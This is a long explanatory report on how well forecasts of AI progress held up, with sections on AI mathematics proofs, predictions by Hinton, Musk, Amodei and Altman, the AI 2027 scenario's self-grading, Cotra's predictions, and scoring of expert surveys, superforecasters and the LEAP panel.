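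He scorns people who say that nobody ever denied AI could do what it has just done, and then promise to reconsider after the next feat. Others reasoned that if AI solved a problem sooner than expected, the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, who has long warned about AI with Yudkowsky, granted this point but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding far more efficient ways to build AI might be too.

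That reply shows where Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree. Both think that the methods behind the proof work best where a computer can check the answers. Marcus concludes that they will do little for most of the economy, while Yudkowsky concludes that they will work on anything that can be tested, including making AI better at building AI. The coming months should provide evidence, since AI companies already measure how much of their own research AI can do.

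Snider agrees that the warning had been given and that AI is now advancing very fast, but thinks the proof should make people less worried. He considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world, because it may now help make later systems safe. He also points out that Claude persisted with an extremely hard task without cheating. Snider and Yudkowsky could draw different lessons because the people who named the warning sign had mostly not said what anyone should believe or do once it appeared.

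### Did anyone say that the AI had to work alone?

Since Marcus and others give so much weight to Alpöge's role, it matters whether people had asked for autonomy before they saw the results.

| Claim | Did the AI have to work alone? |
|---|---|
| Sceptics of about 2006, as Aaronson recalls them | Not specified |
| Sutherland, 2024 | Not specified, though he spoke of an AI "that can prove" it |
| Marcus on OpenAI and the Riemann hypothesis, September 2024 | Not specified in Häggström's account |
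| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | Not specified in Todd's account |
| Marcus and Brundage's task on scientific discoveries, December 2024 | Yes, with "little or no human involvement" |
| Litt, March 2025 | Yes |
| Forecasting panel, 2025 | No |

The last row refers to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. The Riemann proof clearly meets that description. It does not meet Litt's condition, which required an autonomous proof of the same hypothesis, but he had already conceded on other grounds. Marcus had also stated in writing, two years before the proof, that AI would have to work autonomously, so he was entitled to raise the issue. His argument is weaker if he meant to excuse his complaint about the OpenAI employee, because the ambition he had called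 misleading was fulfilled in just over two years, with a mathematician's help.

The Navier–Stokes solution looks closer to autonomous work, since Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 agents as autonomous. The agents built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years, but mathematicians always build on earlier work, so this alone does not count against the agents. A more serious doubt is that Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, disputes OpenAI's account of how its solution began. Aaronson thinks OpenAI started working on the problem after hearing that others were making progress. Knowing that a 26-year-old prize problem is about to be solved, and roughly where the breakthrough will come, is a valuable hint.

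Outsiders can rarely check such claims because the companies ran their unreleased models themselves. The First Proof team tried to fix this in its second round by requiring any company that enters to let the mathematicians prompt its model directly.

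## Did the forecasts of rapid progress hold?

In mathematics, AI advanced faster than almost anyone had forecast. In other fields, the best-known optimists have mostly been too early, as Simon and Minsky were. But they forecast different things, which can happen years apart: that AI will be able to do a task, that people will use it for that task, or that it will take the jobs of the people who do the task now.

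### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% over that decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures.

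The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks Hinton wrong because the number of radiologists rose. That refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but his forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and a hospital with excellent software might still need as many radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) compares his prediction with a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those staff are the technologists who operate the scanners, and he had not mentioned their jobs.

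On ability, the five-year forecast failed, because in 2021 no system read the whole range of scans better than radiologists. The ten-year forecast is closer to holding. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and pick out urgent scans, and some that draft an interpretation. Wu still wants radiologists to know enough to notice when the machine is wrong. The need for that check means the systems' superiority is far from "completely obvious", though it doesn't settle whether they read scans better than radiologists.

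In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. That accurately describes his forecast, but it doesn't fit his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if he expected their jobs to disappear. If medical schools had followed that advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

### Musk, Amodei and Altman

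In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Taylor judged this "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make the guess hard to grade. In 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure". In August 2026, he forecast superhuman ability at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, so his deadline has stayed between one and two years away.

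Marcus calls the latest version the old prediction with the date quietly pushed back, but the wording has improved because a single digital task that people still do better than AI would refute it. Musk reasoned in 2024 partly from the claim that the AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 review for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin puts the growth in available computing at about threefold.

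In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The forecast was about how much AI would be used, and it gave a number and a date, but he did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Taylor took September 2025 as the end of the six months, marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense", and rejected lines of code as a measure. The forecast was most likely to come true at Anthropic, and the company's own figure was 80% in mid-2026, according to Wiblin.

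Amodei also warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a year later he was arguing that it might expand some kinds of work. He has thus already softened the warning, though nobody can check it before 2030.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, but whether it was depends on what "join" means. Agents that book trips or order food attracted few users that year. Programmers adopted agents much faster, and in December, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, many began handing over whole projects. For programming, Altman was right or a few months early. For most other jobs he was clearly too early, since agents were still struggling to run a small shop in July 2026. In September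 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, but that he now thought it might happen.

### Forecasts that held

Taylor graded twelve forecasts about 2025 and marked only one, Marcus's, as simply correct. One person had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem that year, which was about nine months too early. Another of the twelve was Taylor's own, in which she had underestimated LLMs. She warns that people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to be those who expect fast progress.

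Several forecasts about 2026 did better:

| Forecast | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser: models will work alone "for full days" by mid-2026 | Held for well-specified software tasks, about half the time | The evaluation group METR |
| Eric Schmidt: AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year | Held for parts of mathematics | Mathematicians |
| OpenAI: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Far exceeded | Mathematicians and the Lean proof checker |
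| OpenAI: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |

Schmidt made his forecast in 2025, and it may be the one that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Schrittwieser's forecast needs a qualification. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person who is new to the code. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. An employer could not yet leave a day's work to such a model without checking it.

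OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its target for the intern. OpenAI had set the target, chosen the word "intern" and judged its own success. In November it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Managers would disagree about whether that performance qualifies as an intern's.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

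AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by a small group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027, then speeds up AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

The authors did not think every detail of this scenario was the most likely outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such a takeoff, but his median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another author, says they chose to write a detailed story because it gives people specific hypotheses to check, although vague statements are more likely to be true.

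*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks the scenario's forecasts using a pace multiplier, which in the simplest case is the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time it took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, after two months, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six. Progress on valuation was therefore 2/6, or about a third, of the predicted pace.

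Averaged over all categories, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure can be converted into dates using the scenario's takeoff, which starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33.

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow down, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

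The average combined very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the forecasters had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks that models could handle grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model actually implied. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a score of 75%, but they chose the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing.

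A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed to how much AI speeds up AI research, the category that matters most to the story. The authors themselves estimated that this was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but only indirect evidence about the speed of research.

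By July 2026 the authors' overall figure was about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%. Some of that rise may have come about because they dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They disclosed this change, and the new figure may be a better guide to the current pace, but it no longer covers the whole forecast. They also wondered whether they should have worded their least accurate prediction, on how much the public cares about AI, differently. Perhaps they should have, but they raised the problem after the prediction had missed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also concedes outright that China had apparently not merged its AI projects and that AI companies were less secure than in the story.

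*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post by an outside party, gave a more favorable result for the first few months. It found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is one month late on a five-month forecast, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

### Later, then sooner

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. The table gives their medians for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

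| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Their timelines had lengthened during 2025, as progress lagged behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from reliably doing tasks that take a person three years to reliably doing tasks that take one year. He gave his reason, but the lower requirement makes his forecast date earlier without any new measurement.

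The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they meant that a company would prefer an all-AI staff to the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues relied most on a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on a set of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027.

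They admitted that such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and they looked for the reason. That was an honest response to a surprise, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one company, METR called the 80% a guess, and the public report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing as the cause. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmarks were, METR's 1.9 could be as low as 1.1, which would leave very little to explain.

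Their new forecast at least has a clear date. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But the 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies do slow down, as the authors want, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

### Cotra's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, set a better example in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas, she named one task that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year and a harder one that she put at about 20%. She scored her forecasts there early, in August.

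| Area | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organizing | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Nearly done | A longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
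| Making games | A simple game lasting two hours | Probably done | A ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Her percentages imply that AI should manage about five of the ten by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had managed four on a generous count, and she concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The pairs show that AI progressed much faster than she expected in mathematics and roughly as she expected in organizing events.

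Some of the scoring is loose. When Cotra wrote about a journal paper, she had the mathematics itself in mind, but readers objected that AI could not explain its results well enough to write one. She also delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which disagreed about the birthday party. Fable judged that it had probably happened without anyone publishing it. Sol doubted this, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view.

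Her median forecast for Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks at the end of 2026 was 169, which was too low, as Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The previous year, her benchmark forecasts had been mostly too high, but she had badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting $17 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. For 2026 she also gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control.

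### Did anyone say what would show that scaling had failed?

Many of these forecasts depend on the scaling claim, that AI will keep improving as companies put more computing power and data into similar models. A narrow version of this claim is easy to test, because researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as the model and its data grow. A large model that did much worse than the formulas predict would count against them. But the formulas do not give the point at which a model can plan or do research, so they cannot test the claim that scaling will lead to general intelligence.

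The forecasters here offered only partial conditions for changing their minds on that broader claim. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that if nobody at the AI companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress had seemed plausible in 2025 and had not happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a general rule of moving their dates back in proportion if progress was slow. They followed it, but a rule like this can only postpone the forecast. Even progress at 30% of the predicted pace would have moved the date later without giving them a reason to abandon scaling.

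Reinforcement learning made it harder to judge whether the forecasts held. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had completed a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, yet AI had still improved quickly. Wiblin attributes the capable agents of late 2025 to scaling combined with reinforcement learning. He notes that nobody had visibly solved the problems sceptics thought stood in the way, such as learning continually from experience.

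If the original claim was that bigger text predictors would be enough, the gains from reinforcement learning don't support it, because large models without that training still did badly at planning and on Chollet's puzzles. If the claim was only that more computing power brings more ability, it has held up well, but almost any successful method that uses a lot of computing power would confirm it.

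The repair was still progressive by Lakatos's test. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, which implies that AI should improve faster at such tasks than at messy ones. METR and others have found this pattern. It fits both the rush of results in mathematics, where tools such as Lean let computers check more answers, and the trouble agents have with running a shop. The repaired claim therefore predicts less progress than the original did on work that computers can't check.

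Each year, available computing has roughly tripled and Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points. An optimist could still commit now to giving up the broad claim if computing keeps tripling for two more years but the index, with new and harder benchmarks added, rises by fewer than ten points in total.

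## How well did surveys and forecasting panels do?

People like Musk and Amodei get attention partly because their forecasts are bold. Surveys and forecasting panels put the same dated questions to hundreds of people, so they give a fairer picture of what informed people expected. Most of these groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But one group forecast 2025 quite well, and most have so far been right to expect little change in the wider economy.

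### Scoring a probability

A forecaster shows good calibration if the things they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results. Lower is better. Suppose someone forecasts ten events, gives each the same probability p, and six occur. The score is

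[6 × (1 − p)² + 4 × p²] / 10

| Probability given to each event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |

If six of ten events happen, a sceptic who gives each one a 5% chance scores much worse than someone who gives each one 50%. Giving each one 60% matches how often the events happened, but a forecaster who can tell them apart, giving 90% to the six that happen and 10% to the other four, does far better, with a Brier score of 0.01 (0 is perfect).

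Like the bets, AI milestones often depend on the same few advances, which makes forecasts of them hard to score fairly. Suppose ten milestones all depend on whether one new training method works, and a forecaster has good reason to give it a 30% chance. Her Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.09 if the method fails and 0.49 if it works, though her judgement was the same in both cases. One bad year is therefore weaker evidence against a panel than misses in the same direction over several years.

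### Laundry, essays and Angry Birds

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. About a fifth of them, 352 people, answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledged that experts on politics had predicted worse than crude extrapolation. But it expressed hope that AI would progress as regularly as computer hardware, and noted that many of the milestones would soon be checkable.

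In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the experts' forecasts after ChatGPT came out. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right. The only milestone that fell outside their 90% ranges was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still could not do.

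Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too late, because no median date fell before 2024, so a check made so soon could find only early arrivals. Stronger evidence is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If such estimates had been accurate, at most about three of the survey's 32 milestones would have come that early. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more within three months of the survey, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

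Alexander suspects that many respondents may have put moderately hard tasks five or ten years away whenever anyone asked, because that sounded reasonable, rather than really forecasting a date. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would mean respondents kept to the same date, and six years, which would mean they always put the milestone the same number of years away.

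The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. The headline years from these surveys also depend on the analyst's choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to choose how to fit a curve to them and how to combine the curves.

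The 2016 experts' forecasts look less balanced now than when Alexander checked them. The furthest date they gave was 2066, for AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The 2022 group predicted 2037, and AI did it in 2026. As late as December 2024, researchers' median forecast for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054.

### Professional forecasters do worse

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly done very well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which some of them predicted the best AI scores as of June 2022 on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

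Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, though he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. His forecasts for July 2023 were much better, with both results near the middle of his ranges.

The Forecasting Research Institute organized the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields could change each other's minds. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks and competitions.

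| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. However, the sample is only four related questions, and all of them resolved yes, which penalizes low forecasts.

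Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect more progress, which made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by machines.

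Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for MATH, but many of the questions were about rare disasters or things that change slowly.

Discussion between experts and superforecasters did not always improve their forecasts. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. According to a commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post who looked up the details, the experts started much higher and lowered their forecasts after talking to the superforecasters. In 2023, the post's author already expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025.

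### A good year for forecasters

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organizers. Most respondents were early in their careers and came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
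|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

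The first two forecasts were almost exactly right, and the programming forecast was too high. These results are the best evidence against the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI. But the forecasts covered only a year, and the respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Even they predicted only about half the actual revenue. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

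Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' hacking risk, 30% for the risk from weapons such as biological ones, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings went up, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later.

### 339 experts, every month

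The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is the most careful of these projects. It has 339 experts, including widely cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Each month the experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer questions with detailed resolution criteria, and the organizers pay prizes for accuracy.

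*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) gives the medians for mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute published the medians for programming in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and those for time horizons in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the outcomes come from Todd, who took part in LEAP and compared its forecasts with events in October 2026.

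| Question | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 31% | 40% |
| FrontierMath by the end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming, in 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
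| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

The median expert gave AI a one-in-four chance of scoring above 93% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the public expected a score of just 50% by then. AI passed 93% more than four years early. LEAP's experts also predicted the 2025 score less accurately than AI Digest's readers, although the experts answered about half a year later. One reason may be that LEAP's organizers gave them a starting score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while AI Digest's readers could see that OpenAI's o3 had reached 24%.

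The programming result looks even worse, because a model beat the experts' forecast for 2030 only weeks after they gave it. But the hard set had just 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. A reader pointed out that the four best models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five, scoring 33%. On such a small test, a modest improvement could easily look large, which is a good reason for forecasters to give a wide range.

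One mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", arguing that the models copy patterns in language. Panelists who gave high probabilities for the Millennium problems often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. Some sceptics dismissed such talk from companies, and one quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was very far from producing anything serious about the problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them 20 months after the DeepMind head's remark.

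Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and experts somewhat less. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. "Slightly" understates the longer delays, which were up to three times the promised time. The findings favor Todd's own view, as he had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030. But he also checked his own five panel forecasts and found that two fell outside his ranges, both because he had expected too little.

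### Why did the forecasts run slow?

Progress sped up in 2024, and many people expected it to slow down again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, explains why that seemed sensible. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models appeared to come from letting them think for longer. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute was practical, but there weren't enough chips in the world to increase it another tenfold or hundredfold for everyday use. Reinforcement learning also used enormous computing power relative to how much models learned from it. During 2025 the central forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

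Wiblin was unsure of this argument even in January 2026, because AI companies had always found something else to scale up when one method ran out. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one, which continued.

Todd also blames himself for misreading growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the score by the same factor. A step that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would also take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so the odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) are a better measure for high scores.

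On FrontierMath, extrapolating in percentage points instead of odds would explain little of a forecaster's error. The top score rose from 19% to 40% between April and December 2025, and the odds nearly tripled, from about 0.23 to 0.67. If the odds had nearly tripled again over the next eight or nine months, the score would have reached about 65%. Adding another 21 points would have given 61%. The actual score was 94%, with odds of nearly 16 to 1. Progress had accelerated on both scales, so extending the 2025 trend on either one would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

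Forecasters also misjudged how hard the benchmarks were. Matthew Barnett discovered this when he finally looked at the problems in MATH. MATH's creators had made a similar mistake when they wrote that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would probably need better algorithms. In their summary, LEAP's organizers said FrontierMath problems might take a mathematics PhD student several days, but a quarter of the problems were at the level of a very good undergraduate or an Olympiad contestant.

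*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, by the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, after allowing for another 10% that might contain errors. That may well have been right about those models, but a later model scored 94%, which required solving most of the problems in that 20%.

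These explanations came after the results, so they could be excuses. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate. As an example, he cites his forecast that by the end of 2026 models would do six-hour tasks with 80% success, when most people said about three hours. In October, his forecast seemed on track.

### The economy has changed much less

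The same groups have done better on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and he reports none. The arguments for caution, which were badly wrong about benchmarks, seem to have been right here. Many LEAP panelists argued that regulations, shortages and old habits would slow the use of AI however good it became.

The longer forecasts, which nobody can score until 2030, are also modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared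 with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

Forecasters have underestimated some economic measures, though. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. LEAP's panelists and others expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The economy is so large that this faster-than-expected adoption hardly showed in the totals.

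LEAP's panelists have changed their minds a little. In the spring of 2026 the organizers repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale on which electricity is at level 8 and farming at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A small change is defensible if benchmark results are weak evidence about AI's impact on society, but the panelists had not said beforehand how much a surprising benchmark result should change their views.

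Some of the panel's most quoted forecasts are forecasts of panelists' opinions. LEAP's organizers asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had made "rapid" progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The organizers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. Readers spotted the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project.

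In the 2026 survey, the experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. They defined AGI as a system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based profession better than a very good professional, at no more than five times the cost. A panelist who expects AGI by 2035 could still give a later date if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it.

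## How often did goalposts move, and when was that justified?

Nobody knows how often critics and enthusiasts have moved the goalposts, because nobody has kept a full record of what they said would change their minds. Forecasting panels record every question before anyone knows the answer, which makes it possible to calculate how often the panelists were wrong. A fair count of moved goalposts would need a list of stated conditions compiled in advance, a check on which ones AI systems met, and a note of what each person said afterwards. The attempts so far cover one person each, or only forecasts that failed.

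### Scoring the sceptics

The largest attempt is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026) by the web user davegoldblatt, who extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate when he criticized a specific technical fault.

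The results varied a lot by topic. In a discussion on frontpage, a site that republishes Hacker News threads, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination (LLMs making things up) and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble. The evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, and Marcus made more of those claims as the contrary evidence grew.

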